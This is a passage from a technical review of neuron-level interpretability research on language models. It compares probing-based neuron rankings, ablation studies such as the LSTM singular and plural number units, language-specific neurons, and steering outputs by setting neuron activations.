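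Some sentence tasks needed very few neurons: ten to recognise whether two Quora questions ask the same thing, and 30 to classify the sentiment of film reviews. But Dalvi and colleagues had first trained BERT further on each of these tasks, which rewards the model for gathering the answer in the vector that the classifier reads. The small sets are therefore weak evidence of how BERT represents sentiment before that training.

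None of these tests changed BERT itself, which may still need the discarded neurons to compute the ones Dalvi and colleagues kept.

### Separating the probe from the ranking

Most of these studies judged a ranking by the accuracy of a probe that uses its top neurons, often the same kind of probe that had produced the ranking. Antverg and Belinkov object that this accuracy depends on the quality of the probe as well as the quality of the ranking. Suppose one probe scores 92 per cent with its own ranking and 90 per cent with a random one, while another scores 88 and 70 per cent. The second probe's ranking adds 18 points over a random one and the first's adds only 2, even though the first probe is more accurate with its own ranking.

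To separate the two, they tested the linear probe of Dalvi and colleagues and the Gaussian probe of Torroba Hennigen and colleagues with the same seven rankings. These were the linear, Gaussian and Probeless rankings, the reverse of each, and a random one. They ran the tests on multilingual BERT for 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer, such as Spanish gender in layer 2.

Almost half of the combinations gave the result one would hope for, with all the normal rankings beating the random one and the random one beating all the reversed ones, whichever probe was used. In the rest, the choice of probe could affect accuracy more than the choice of neurons. Sometimes the Gaussian probe, given enough neurons, was more accurate with a random or even a reversed ranking than the linear probe was with its own best neurons. In other cases the linear probe beat the Gaussian one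 in the same way.

Memorisation explains many of the Gaussian probe's wins. Above a certain number of neurons, its selectivity was lower than the linear probe's in all 156 combinations. The wins explained by memorisation include most of the part-of-speech tests, where remembering individual words is a good strategy because many of them belong to closed classes. Where the linear probe won, few or none of the informative neurons had the normal distribution that the Gaussian probe assumes. The Gaussian probe's accuracy could then fall as it received more neurons, sometimes below the accuracy of always guessing the most common label.

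These results are a reason not to compare methods by each probe's accuracy with its own ranking, but they don't show that the rankings are worthless. With the probe held fixed, accuracy was usually higher with the top-ranked neurons than with random ones, and higher with random ones than with the bottom-ranked. Fixing the probe also allows a fair comparison of rankings. Even the linear probe did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own when the sets of neurons were small, though its own ranking was better for larger sets. Antverg and Belinkov suggest that the Gaussian method's greedy selection misses more good combinations as the set grows, and that the method passes over informative neurons whose activations aren't normally distributed.

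Antverg and Belinkov also compared the top 100 neurons of different rankings directly. Two random sets of 100 from the 768 neurons in a layer would share about 13 neurons (100 × 100 / 768). The Probeless rankings for number in Spanish and number in French shared 70. Since the two rankings come from different words and sentences, this is good evidence that multilingual BERT encodes number in similar neurons for both languages. The Gaussian rankings rarely agreed across languages, which Antverg and Belinkov consider a possible weakness of the Gaussian method.

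High probe accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the selected neurons. Probeless usually did worse than the other two rankings in the probe tests, but when Antverg and Belinkov changed activations inside the model, the neurons Probeless selected generally had more effect on the predicted words. Stańczak and colleagues score probes by how much information they extract, and acknowledge a similar gap between this score and the aim of finding which parts of a model encode a property.

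### Scoring methods by agreement

Nobody has a list of the correct neurons for nouns in BERT against which to check a ranking. Fan and colleagues therefore proposed to judge ranking methods by how far they agree with one another. They first showed why probe accuracy is a poor substitute. For each part of speech in BERT, they trained an ordinary linear classifier to tell words with that tag from an equal number of other words. These are the average accuracies over all tags and layers:

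| Neurons chosen by | 30 neurons | 50 neurons | 100 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe with L2 penalty | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Linear probe with L1 penalty | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Probeless | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| IoU | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Random choice | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

A probe using 100 randomly chosen neurons reaches an accuracy of 0.92, only 3 to 6 points below probes using neurons chosen by the ranking methods. Guessing would give 0.5, because the probe only has to separate one tag from the rest and both groups are the same size. The 0.92 therefore can't be compared with the accuracies above 90 per cent for full part-of-speech tagging, where the probe chooses among dozens of tags.

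Fan and colleagues attribute the high random score to the classifier's capacity to memorise. The score could also mean that most neurons carry information about parts of speech, as the tests with bottom-ranked neurons suggest. A control task with random labels would help separate these explanations. In either case, accuracy with 100 neurons barely distinguishes a good ranking from a poor one. The table also favours the linear probes, as expected when the test is itself a linear classifier.

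The first measure of agreement, AvgOverlap, takes the top s neurons from each method. For any two methods, it divides the number of neurons in both lists by the number in at least one of them. A method's score is the average of this value over all the other methods. The second measure, NeuronVote, gives more weight to neurons near the top. To score a method, neurons get points for their positions in each of the other methods' lists, with the most points for first place. The s neurons with the most points form a consensus list, and the method's score is the overlap between its own list and the consensus list.

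For example, suppose three methods each list three neurons:

- Method 1: a, b, c
- Method 2: a, b, d
- Method 3: b, e, f

Methods 1 and 2 share two of the four distinct neurons in their lists, and methods 1 and 3 share one of five, so method 1's AvgOverlap is (0.5 + 0.2)/2 = 0.35. For NeuronVote, the first, second and third neurons in each of the lists from methods 2 and 3 get 3, 2 and 1 points. Neuron b gets 5 points in total, a gets 3, e gets 2, and d and f get 1 each, so the consensus list is b, a, e. Method 1's list shares two of four distinct neurons with the consensus list, so its NeuronVote score is 0.5.

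Fan and colleagues compared six methods on BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R, using the top 10, 30 and 50 neurons of layers 1, 6 and 12. The average scores for parts of speech in BERT were:

| Method | AvgOverlap | NeuronVote |
|---|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.269 | 0.532 |
| Linear probe, L1 and L2 penalties | 0.258 | 0.514 |
| Linear probe, L1 penalty | 0.240 | 0.473 |
| Linear probe, L2 penalty | 0.177 | 0.362 |
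| IoU | 0.156 | 0.365 |
| Gaussian | 0.086 | 0.169 |
| Random choice | 0.021 | 0.021 |

All six methods agree far more than they would by chance, which suggests that they respond to something real in the activations. Probeless was also the most stable across layers. In BERT, its NeuronVote score fell only from 0.550 in layer 6 to 0.515 in layer 12, while the score of the linear probe with both penalties fell from 0.544 to 0.391. Fan and colleagues suggest that the last layer's neurons are harder to rank because they are highly correlated.

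According to the paper's summary, the methods share more than 60 per cent of their top neurons, but this holds only for the closest pairs. The linear probe with both L1 and L2 penalties shared up to 66 per cent with Probeless and 64 per cent with the L1 probe. The L2 probe shared at most 29 per cent with any other method, even though it had the highest accuracy in the classifier test. Probeless and IoU, which both work from activations without training a classifier, shared at most 30 per cent with each other.

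Agreement between the methods is not strong evidence that they are right, because they can also agree by sharing a bias. Fan and colleagues point out that several similar methods can raise one another's scores and lower those of the rest. Three of their six methods are linear probes that differ only in their penalties. They find the agreement between Probeless and the two probes with an L1 penalty more impressive, because these methods are so different. However, the methods are more alike than they seem, since Probeless and a strong L1 penalty can both favour a neuron with a large raw difference between its class averages over one that separates the classes more cleanly.

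A low score can also reflect a different aim. The Gaussian method tends to skip near-copies of neurons it has already chosen, while Probeless and IoU rank them highly, so the lists differ even if every method evaluates each neuron correctly. Fan and colleagues treat the Gaussian method's low score as a reason to doubt it, and cite Antverg and Belinkov's finding that it memorises. But Antverg and Belinkov attribute the memorisation to the Gaussian probe, not to its ranking, and the Gaussian ranking was the best for small sets.

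All six methods also learn from the same labelled words, so they can all make the same mistake. For instance, determiners are very frequent. If BERT had neurons that tracked word frequency, their activations would differ sharply between determiners and most other words. Every method could then rank these neurons near the top for determiners, and the methods would agree closely even though the neurons encode frequency rather than whether a word is a determiner.

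## Removing neurons and measuring what breaks

Different ranking methods can identify the same BERT neurons as encoding determiners even if the model doesn't use those neurons. Ablating the neurons in the model itself tests more directly whether it uses them, but the result depends on the value that replaces each activation and on how well the rest of the network works without them.

### Choosing the replacement value

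Most of the studies below set a neuron's activation to zero, even though zero may be an abnormal value for that neuron. Suppose a neuron's activation is usually around 5 and varies by about 1 from word to word, and the next layer multiplies it by 2. The normal variation shifts the next layer's sum by about 2, but zeroing the neuron shifts it by about 10. The model may then fail only because such a sum never occurred in training.

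Mean ablation avoids this problem, but the average isn't always neutral either. The activations of Radford and colleagues' sentiment neuron form two peaks, one for negative and one for positive reviews, so few reviews produce its average value. For other neurons, zero carries information. Dalvi and colleagues found a neuron in a translation model that is strongly negative at the start of a sentence, near zero in the middle and strongly positive at the end. Zeroing it gives every word the value of a mid-sentence word. The neuron's average is probably close to zero too, so mean ablation would do much the same.

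### Comparing with random neurons

Removing almost any group of neurons does some damage, so researchers compare the chosen set with a matched random baseline. They remove many random sets of the same size, one at a time, and measure the damage from each. If 10 of 1,000 random sets lower accuracy at least as much as the chosen set does, the p-value is about 0.01.

Removing an equal number of random neurons may not be an adequate baseline, because zeroing neurons with large activations disturbs a network more than zeroing equally many with small ones, whatever they encode. A stricter baseline would draw random neurons from the same layers and with activations of similar size. Some studies instead compare removing the top-ranked neurons with removing the bottom-ranked ones. This is a weaker test because the bottom neurons were already ranked as unimportant, and removing ordinary neurons might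 do nearly as much damage as removing the top ones.

### Two neurons for singular and plural

Some of the best evidence that a language model relies on single neurons comes from Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*. They studied subject-verb agreement. In "The boy near the cars greets the guy", the verb must agree with "boy", not the closer noun "cars".

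Lakretz and colleagues used an existing LSTM with two layers of 650 neurons, trained on Wikipedia to predict the next word, with no special training on subject-verb agreement. They generated sentences of several types, with 600 for each combination of singular and plural nouns. They gave the model each sentence up to the verb and counted its answer as correct if the verb form that matched the subject got the higher probability, such as "greets" over "greet" for a singular subject. Guessing would be right half the time.

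They then zeroed each of the 1,300 neurons in turn and repeated the tests. Two neurons in the second layer, numbers 776 and 988, stood out. These are the accuracies in per cent, with a dash where the loss was below 10 per cent:

| Text before the verb | Intact model | 776 zeroed | 988 zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy | 100 | – | – |
| The boys | 100 | – | – |
| The boy openly and deliberately | 98.7 | – | 82.0 |
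| The boys openly and deliberately | 99.3 | 79.2 | – |
| The boy near the car | 99.2 | – | – |
| The boys near the cars | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| The boy near the cars | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| The boys near the car | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |

Zeroing neuron 776 greatly reduced accuracy only when the subject was plural, and zeroing neuron 988 did so only when it was singular, so Lakretz and colleagues call them the plural unit and the singular unit. No other neuron, when zeroed, consistently brought accuracy close to 50 per cent on sentences where the two nouns differ in number.

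These neurons use their gates to hold on to the subject's number. When the model reads "boy", the singular unit's forget gate drops, which clears the old value, and its input gate opens to store a new one. The forget gate then stays near 1 and the input gate near 0, so "cars" can't overwrite the stored value. The output gate opens just before the verb. The stored value for a singular subject is strongly negative, and so are the neuron's weights to singular verb forms, so their product is positive and makes "greets" more likely. The plural unit works the same way for plural subjects.

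The real gates follow this scheme, except that the input gate does not close completely until one word after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this helps with compound nouns, in which the second noun carries the number.

This pattern also explains why each ablation affects only one kind of subject. The singular unit is normally close to zero after a plural subject, so zeroing it changes little there. After a singular subject, zeroing it leaves both number units inactive, and the model does no better than chance. Mean ablation might have separated the two cases less clearly, since it would add part of a singular signal to every sentence with a plural subject.

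### A neuron that controls the gates

Something in the network has to keep the input gates closed until the verb arrives, so Lakretz and colleagues looked for neurons that track sentence structure. For each word, they counted the phrases that had begun but not yet ended, and trained a linear regression to predict this count from the activity of all the neurons. The regression explained 85 per cent of the variance on new data. They gave the name "syntax units" to the few neurons with unusually large weights in the regression.

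Since weights can be misleading when neurons are correlated, they also zeroed the syntax units as a group. On four of five tests with an intervening noun, this lowered accuracy significantly more than zeroing 1,000 random sets of the same size did. On the fifth, the difference was borderline (p = 0.052).

One syntax unit, neuron 1150, has an especially clear pattern. Its activation rises between a subject and its verb and drops right after the verb, even when a relative clause with its own verb comes in between. Its connections to the number units are among the strongest those units receive. The weights to their forget gates are 8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above average, and the weights to their input gates are 16.2 and 7.2 below average. When neuron 1150 is active, it therefore pushes the forget gates towards 1 and the input gates towards 0, which preserves the stored number.

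However, the search that zeroed every neuron in turn included neuron 1150, and only the two number units had an exceptional effect when zeroed. Either other neurons help to control the gates, or the number units can work reasonably well without neuron 1150's signal. The weights show how neuron 1150 could control the gates, but they don't establish that the model depends on it.

### Backup neurons for short sentences

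Removing either number unit hardly affects the model's performance on simple sentences such as "The boy greets the guy". To find out why, Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the subject's number from the activations at the subject, excluding those of the two number units. They then applied it to later words in sentences whose two nouns differed in number.

The classifier worked well until the second noun, where its score fell to about 0 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It was wrong nearly every time because the activations had switched from encoding the grammatical number of "boy" to encoding that of "cars". Lakretz and colleagues identified ten neurons in the second layer that behave like this and called them short-range number units. Zeroing these ten, with or without the two long-range units, lowered accuracy on the easier sentences significantly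 more than zeroing random sets of the same size (p < 0.01).

So the model stores grammatical number at least twice, and the distributed copy is enough when no other noun comes between the subject and the verb. Removing one neuron at a time and testing only short sentences would have missed both number units.

### Predicting where the model fails

Because the model has so few neurons for long-distance agreement, it should have trouble tracking two subjects at once. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020) tested this prediction in Italian. An Italian LSTM of the same kind handles nested sentences better than the English one.

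They first checked that number units were not unique to one English model. They took the existing Italian model and trained 19 more that differed only in their starting weights. For each model, they ranked neurons by how much damage zeroing each one alone caused, and then zeroed the top one, the top two, and so on up to the top ten. On sentences with a plural subject and a singular noun before the verb, average accuracy fell to chance after they zeroed two neurons and to about 10 per cent when they zeroed more. Accuracy that far below 50 per cent means the models almost always chose the singular verb, which appears to be their default.

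In 19 of the 20 models, the neuron whose removal did the most damage had the same kind of gating as the English number units. In seven of them, it handled both numbers, taking negative values for singular and positive values for plural. Gender agreement between a noun and an adjective also depended on few neurons. When the two nouns differed in gender, removing three neurons lowered average accuracy to between 52 and 56 per cent.

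The prediction concerns intact models and sentences such as "The boys that the farmer near the fathers watches know the daughters". While the number unit stores the plural of "boys" until "know", the model has no reliable way to carry the singular of "farmer" past "fathers" to "watches". It should therefore make more mistakes on the inner verb, "watches", than on the outer verb, "know", even though the inner verb is closer to its subject.

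When one clause was nested inside another and their subjects differed in number, the model got the inner verb wrong more than half the time but stayed above chance on the outer verb. It also stayed above chance on the inner verb when that verb directly followed its subject, where the short-range units can help. It made almost no errors when the two clauses came one after the other, as in "The son says that the friend next to the boy knows". In such sentences the number unit returned to its baseline after the first verb and then stored the second subject's number.

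In an experiment, 61 Italian speakers also made more errors on the inner verb than on the outer one, though they remained above chance. The model's failure is stronger evidence about what the neurons do. It occurs where one would expect from the number units' limited capacity, and abnormal activations can't explain it because no one had altered the model.

### Removing neurons from translation models

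The agreement studies looked for neurons behind one ability, but others have asked which neurons matter most for a model's whole task. In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) trained LSTM models to translate English into five languages, and another set of models to reproduce the English. They ranked the 500 neurons in the encoder's top layer by comparing models trained on different data, which required no linguistic labels.

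One ranking uses the same cross-model correlation as Dalvi and colleagues, but takes the absolute value of each correlation. A second finds each neuron's best match in each of the other models and keeps the lowest of these correlations, which favours neurons that recur in every model. A third predicts each neuron from all the neurons of another model together, so it can find information that is spread over many neurons in that model.

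To test the rankings, Bau and colleagues ran the encoder normally, zeroed the chosen neurons for every word, and passed the result to the decoder, which produces the translation. They measured quality in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with human translations. In an English-Spanish model, removing the top 50 neurons lowered the score by 15 to 20 points with each of the three rankings, while removing the bottom 50 lowered it by 2 to 3.

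They also ranked directions in the encoder's space, each a weighted combination of neurons. Removing the top five directions lowered BLEU by 15 points, about as much as removing the top 50 neurons. This suggests that the information the decoder needs is not neatly divided among single neurons, even in an LSTM, whose architecture favours such a division.

Dalvi and colleagues found the same contrast in translation models with 2,000 encoder neurons. Removing the top 50 neurons in their cross-model ranking lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, while removing the bottom 50 lowered it by 0.5. Their language models' predictions also worsened much more when they removed neurons from the top of the ranking than from the bottom.

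Dalvi and colleagues tested whether the models were simply sensitive to neurons with large or highly variable activations. They ranked neurons within a single model by variance, or by how far their activations lie from the mean. These rankings shared less than 10 per cent of their top 50 neurons with the cross-model ranking, and removing their top neurons did less damage. Recurrence across models is therefore a better sign of importance than either measure.

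Dalvi and colleagues also removed neurons in the order given by a probe for parts of speech or for semantic tags. This hurt translation less than removing neurons from the top of the cross-model ranking, but more than removing them from the bottom. Removing the semantic neurons hurt translation slightly more than removing the part-of-speech neurons.

The neurons at the top of the cross-model rankings help explain the difference. Many of them encode a word's position in the sentence. In one of Bau and colleagues' models, position explained 92 per cent of the variance of the top-ranked neuron, and the identity of the current word explained 94 per cent of the variance of the third. A decoder needs information about which words the sentence contains and where they are before it can use a noun tag. The part-of-speech neurons may still matter for translation, but ranking neurons by a linguistic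 property is a poor way to find the ones that matter most.

### Do selective neurons matter more?

Work on image classifiers raised a broader doubt about whether neurons that respond to one thing are especially important. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) scored each neuron by its class selectivity,

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

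where μ_max is the neuron's average activation on the class of images that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average on all other classes. A neuron that is active for only one class scores 1, and one with the same average for every class scores 0. When Morcos and colleagues removed neurons and measured the loss of accuracy, selectivity was a poor predictor of the damage. If this also holds for language models, the neurons that are easiest to describe may reveal little about how the model works.

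In reply, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) measured the damage separately for each class. Removing one neuron could leave overall accuracy almost unchanged but sharply reduce accuracy on a few classes. With 1,000 equally common classes, a drop in one class's accuracy from 80 to 30 per cent lowers overall accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points.

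The singular unit is a similar case in language. Zeroing it lowered accuracy by less than 10 per cent on an established set of agreement sentences drawn from real text, a mix of easy and hard cases. Its importance showed only on sentences that Lakretz and colleagues built for the purpose, with a singular subject and a plural noun before the verb.

This reply shows that some selective neurons matter for specific cases, but not that selectivity is generally a good sign of importance. Lakretz and colleagues found the number units by removing units and measuring the damage, and only then examined what the number units encode. Starting with what units encode would have been less successful, because each of the ten short-range units indicates very accurately whether the current noun is singular or plural, yet removing any one of them has no comparable effect.

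### When removing neurons changes nothing

Researchers can often remove many neurons from a transformer layer without visible effect. Antverg and Belinkov zeroed neurons in multilingual BERT for every word with a given property, such as verbs with a tense, and checked whether the model still predicted the right word. In most combinations of language and property, they could zero about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layer 7 or 12, without raising the error rate.

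With more neurons removed, the model rarely made the errors one would expect from losing tense, such as "made" for "makes". It instead predicted common words such as "and" or "if", and with 600 to 700 neurons removed it mostly predicted punctuation. The choice of ranking made little difference. In some cases, removing neurons from the bottom of a ranking even caused more of the expected errors than removing them from the top.

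The task was easy, however, because Antverg and Belinkov did not hide the words from BERT, so at each position the model only had to reproduce a word it had already received. The remaining 368 neurons may be enough to identify "makes" without separately encoding its tense. The LSTM in the agreement studies had to choose the verb before seeing it. Antverg and Belinkov also found that shifting neurons towards their typical values for another label changed the output much more than zeroing them did.

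Removing a neuron may also have no effect because another neuron carries the same information. Suppose two neurons both have the value 1 for past-tense verbs and 0 for present-tense ones, and a later layer treats a verb as past if their sum is above 0.5. Zeroing either neuron alone leaves a sum of 1 for past-tense verbs, so the layer still treats them as past. Zeroing both makes it treat every verb as present. A search that removes one neuron at a time would give both neurons an importance of zero, although the model uses both.

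A network can also compensate after a neuron is removed, which researchers call self-repair. Suppose an early neuron normally adds 3 points to the score of the correct word, and a later component adds 1. When the early neuron is removed, the later component may respond to its altered input by adding 3 instead. The total then falls only from 4 to 3, so the early neuron appears to contribute 1 point rather than 3. Self-repair differs from redundancy, in which other neurons already carry the same information before the removal.

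Removing neurons in groups can expose redundancy, as it did with the short-range number units. It helps less with self-repair, because later layers can still compensate. Removing very large groups also damages the model broadly, as the punctuation errors show. A null result therefore shows that the model doesn't need a neuron for a particular test, but not whether the intact model uses it.

### Neurons for particular languages

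Recent studies have applied the same approach to multilingual models. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, looked for MLP neurons in models such as Llama 2 that are active mainly for one language. For each neuron, they estimated the probability p_k that its activation is above zero on text in language k, divided these probabilities by their sum to get shares q_k, and computed the entropy

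H = −Σ q_k log q_k

If a neuron is active on 40 per cent of French tokens and 1 per cent of English ones, its shares are 0.976 and 0.024, and its entropy is 0.17 bits. A neuron equally active on both has an entropy of 1 bit. Tang and colleagues selected the neurons with the lowest entropy, leaving out those rarely active in any language. Zeroing the neurons for one language made the model much worse at predicting text in that language and affected other languages much less.

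The other languages act as a control, since general damage to the model should affect them too. But the test doesn't show whether the neurons support grammar, vocabulary or only the choice of which language to write in. In *Language-Specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) tried to use such neurons to improve Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo on tasks in languages with little training data, but neither intervening on the neurons nor training them further was enough. A model may need certain neurons to produce a language even if something else limits its performance in that language.

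In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) asked how a model's first language affects the grammar of its second. They trained small GPT-2 models, each on English and one of 15 first languages. Training on English began at the start for some models and after 16,000, 32,000 or 48,000 of the 64,000 training steps for others.

Issam and colleagues tested the models on BLiMP, a set of 67,000 pairs of English sentences, one grammatical and one not. A model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. To find grammar-related neurons, they compared each neuron's activation at the last token of the two kinds of sentence. In each attention and MLP component, they selected the 5 per cent of neurons that were most reliably more active for grammatical sentences.

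Zeroing these neurons lowered accuracy by about 3 per cent, compared with less than 1 per cent for the same number of random neurons. The effect is specific to these neurons but small. The intact models score above 70 per cent, and guessing would score 50, so the models keep most of their grammatical ability without about 3,200 neurons. Because Issam and colleagues also used BLiMP to select the neurons, the result is weaker evidence of how important they are for English in general.

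The outcome also depended on where they removed neurons. When they instead removed selected dimensions of the layers' outputs, the loss was almost the same as when they removed random ones. This would be expected if the coordinates of the residual stream have no special status. But the attention neurons, whose coordinates also have little special status, mattered slightly more than the MLP neurons, so a privileged basis can't be the whole explanation.

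Issam and colleagues then placed a translation into the first language before each English sentence. Zeroing the selected output dimensions now lowered accuracy by nearly 5 per cent. With the translation, most grammar-related neurons were in the last layers instead of the middle ones. Issam and colleagues attribute the greater damage to limited self-repair, since few layers remain after the removal to compensate for it. This fits the results, but they did not measure whether later layers compensate when the removal comes earlier.

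The translation also changed how much the attention neurons mattered. Removing them tended to do more additional harm when the first language was syntactically close to English. For models trained on English last, the correlation between the additional harm and the distance between the languages was −0.73. The correlation was not significant for the MLP neurons. Issam and colleagues conclude that attention carries the first language's influence into the English sentence, which helps when the two languages are similar and hurts when they are distant.

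## Setting neurons to chosen values to change the output

Setting neurons to values chosen to produce a particular change is a more informative test than removing them, because the failures that follow removal can be hard to interpret. For example, multilingual BERT predicted punctuation after losing most of a layer's neurons, which reveals little about what those neurons encoded. By contrast, if a neuron encodes tense and the model uses that information, setting the neuron to a value typical of present-tense verbs should change "supported" to "supports" and leave the other words unchanged.

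If setting a neuron's value changes the output in a way predicted in advance, that is stronger evidence of the neuron's role than if it only makes the output worse, because the predicted change is unlikely to happen by accident. A damaged model can produce any of tens of thousands of wrong words, and very few of them are the same verb in another tense. Radford and colleagues got a result of this kind when they fixed the sentiment neuron's value and the model wrote favourable or unfavourable reviews depending on the value.

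As with the sentiment neuron, such a result doesn't show that the model stores the property only in the altered neurons. A value the neuron never normally takes may also make later layers behave in ways they don't in the intact model, so the strength of the evidence depends heavily on where the value comes from.

### Changing tense, number and gender in translations

Bau and colleagues tried to change the output of their LSTM translation models. They first looked for encoder neurons whose activation on an English word predicts a property of its translation, such as past tense. They then encoded a sentence, replaced the activations of the most predictive neurons at the words they wanted to change, and let the decoder translate from the altered vectors. To calculate each new value, they took the neuron's average activation on words with the current property and shifted it by some multiple of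 the gap between that average and the average for the desired property. They counted an attempt as a success if alignment software matched the English word to a translated word with the desired property.

These are the best results for translation from English to Spanish:

| Property changed | Neurons altered | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Past to present | 1 | 67% |
| Present to past | 1 | 49% |
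| Number | 5 | 37% |
| Gender | 5 | 21% |

When the success rate for changing tense was highest, the translations lost only about 2 BLEU points. Of 1,225 past-tense words, 820 became present, 85 stayed past, and 311 no longer matched any word with a tense. Of the present-tense words, 8 per cent stayed present and 42 per cent matched no tensed word. Altering one neuron therefore usually removed the old tense but often failed to produce the new one, although some of these words may have had no tensed translation even before the change.

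Number and gender were harder to change, and altering more than five neurons did not help. Bau and colleagues suspect that the model spreads these properties over more neurons. Spanish grammar may also be an obstacle, because most Spanish nouns have a fixed gender and changing the gender often requires a different noun. When they pushed "Las partes interesadas" ("the interested parties") towards the masculine, the model switched to "partidos", which means political parties, and misspelled the adjective.

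Larger changes to a neuron's value eventually ruined the translation. Setting a number neuron to 0.125 turned the same phrase into the correct singular, "La parte interesada". Setting it to 0.5 produced "Gran útil", which is singular but meaningless.

Some of the tense examples needed extreme values. To change "supported" to the present, Bau and colleagues set the tense neuron to −1 for Russian, 10 for Arabic, −20 for French and −50 for Chinese, which does not usually mark tense on verbs. Each value in an LSTM's hidden state lies between −1 and 1, so the neurons could never reach the last three values without intervention. The decoder's output still changed in the predicted direction, but these examples are weaker evidence of how the decoder uses the neuron's normal values.

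### Steering GPT-2 towards a topic

Suau and colleagues applied the same idea to the topic of a text. They steered GPT-2 large with a concept's top K experts, the neurons that best detect it. While the model generated text, they held each of these neurons at its median value on inputs containing the concept.

Their reasoning starts from a standard identity for the probability of a text x given a concept c:

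p(x | c) ∝ p(c | x) p(x)

The factor p(x) is higher for fluent text, and p(c | x) is higher for text that contains the concept. Suau and colleagues treat the experts as the model's own estimate of p(c | x). Forcing more experts to be active should then make the concept more prominent, until the concept outweighs fluency.

Their samples fit this. They gave the model the opening "Once upon a time" and forced different numbers of experts for "bird":

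| Experts forced | Continuation |
|---|---|
| 0 | A friend who used to teach high school English |
| 40 | Valuable treasures and a horse |
| 60 | An invasion of house sparrows |
| 80 | Ancestors riding on "chicken-like air wings" |
| 200 | Mostly the word "bird", over and over |

Two hundred neurons are only 0.048 per cent of those that Suau and colleagues ranked. The expert neurons also appeared to distinguish meanings of the same word. Setting those for "lead" as a position in a race made the model write a sentence about starting at the front and reaching the podium, while setting those for the metal made it write one about nickel, zinc and copper. Neurons that responded only to the word "lead", regardless of its meaning, would not explain this difference.

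However, this evidence consists of sample texts, without a success rate like the one Bau and colleagues measured. The samples also don't show whether forcing neurons that detect birds less well would have had a similar effect. *Self-conditioning pre-trained language models* (2021) uses nearly the same procedure but sets each expert to its expected value given that the concept is present.

### Swapping activations between matched sentences

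For properties such as grammatical number, a realistic value for a neuron can come from a second prompt that differs from the first only in that property. In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) used pairs such as "The athlete" and "The athletes". They ran a model on the singular prompt but gave one neuron its activation from the plural prompt, then measured how far the model's preference moved from "confuses" towards "confuse". The neuron thus receives a value it takes on ordinary text, which may not be true of a constant such as zero.

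For the singular prompt, they measured the model's preference by the ratio

y = p(confuse) / p(confuses)

which is small if the model prefers the correct form. The neuron's natural indirect effect is the average over prompts and verbs of

y_swapped / y_original − 1

For example, if y is 0.02 in the intact model and 0.03 after the swap, the effect is 0.5. Replacing the whole prompt with its plural version gives the total effect. If that raises y from 0.02 to 40, the total effect is 1,999. In GPT-2, total effects for simple sentences were between 1,000 and 5,000. The measure averages relative changes, so a few prompts on which the model was originally very confident can strongly affect it.

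Finlayson and colleagues tested five sizes of GPT-2, as well as Transformer-XL and XLNet, on six sentence types with 300 prompts each. They studied as many neurons per layer as the model's embeddings have dimensions, so these were not the MLP's hidden neurons, and little in the architecture distinguishes their coordinates from other directions in the same space.

Finlayson and colleagues looked at the 5 per cent of neurons in each layer with the largest effects on subject-verb agreement. GPT-2 and Transformer-XL showed two patterns. When the verb came directly after its subject, the effects grew towards the last layers. When anything stood between them, even a single adverb, the effects peaked in the first layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to about zero. The researchers conclude that these models use two mechanisms for agreement, much like the separate long-range and short-range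 units that Lakretz and colleagues found in an LSTM. XLNet showed one pattern for all sentence types, perhaps because of the varying word orders in its training. Models with random weights had effects close to zero after the first layer, so the patterns come from training.

They also checked whether the same neurons had large effects in different sentence types. In layer 21 of the 24-layer GPT-2, the overlap was greater between types with similar syntax, such as two with a relative clause between subject and verb. But they reported the layer where the overlap best matched their own ratings of similarity, and with so many layers to choose from, some of the match could be luck.

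In larger versions of GPT-2, the maximum effects were smaller and spread over more layers. This suggests that single neurons matter less in larger models, even though the overall patterns were similar.

Finlayson and colleagues found no consistent pattern for GPT-2's attention heads. According to *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), how far different constructions share such components is still largely unexplored. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) extends the claim of overlapping neurons from different sentence structures to different types of agreement.

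### Agreement neurons in several languages

A neuron with a large effect on "The athlete confuses" might just help the model complete common word pairs. Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, tested this by swapping activations between word pairs such as "police officer" and "coaxial cable". They also tested neurons that link nouns to typical adjectives, as in "red apple". In both multilingual BERT and XGLM, a multilingual model that predicts the next word, the 30 neurons with the largest effects in these tests had almost no overlap with the top 30 for English agreement.

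The top 30 neurons for different English sentence types overlapped far more than chance would produce. Two random sets of 30 from multilingual BERT's 9,984 neurons have only about a 9 per cent chance of sharing even one. So some neurons seem to affect agreement in general, while others affect it in particular structures.

The neurons overlapped much less across languages. Mueller and colleagues translated the sentences into French, German, Dutch and Finnish. In XGLM, more neurons recurred across languages than expected by chance, but most were specific to one language. In multilingual BERT, the overlap was rarely significant.

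This seems to conflict with Antverg and Belinkov's finding that multilingual BERT's top neurons for number overlap heavily between Spanish and French. However, their Probeless method ranks neurons by comparing average activations, while Mueller and colleagues ranked them by their effect on the choice of verb. Multilingual BERT may encode number in similar neurons across languages but rely most on different neurons in each language for agreement.

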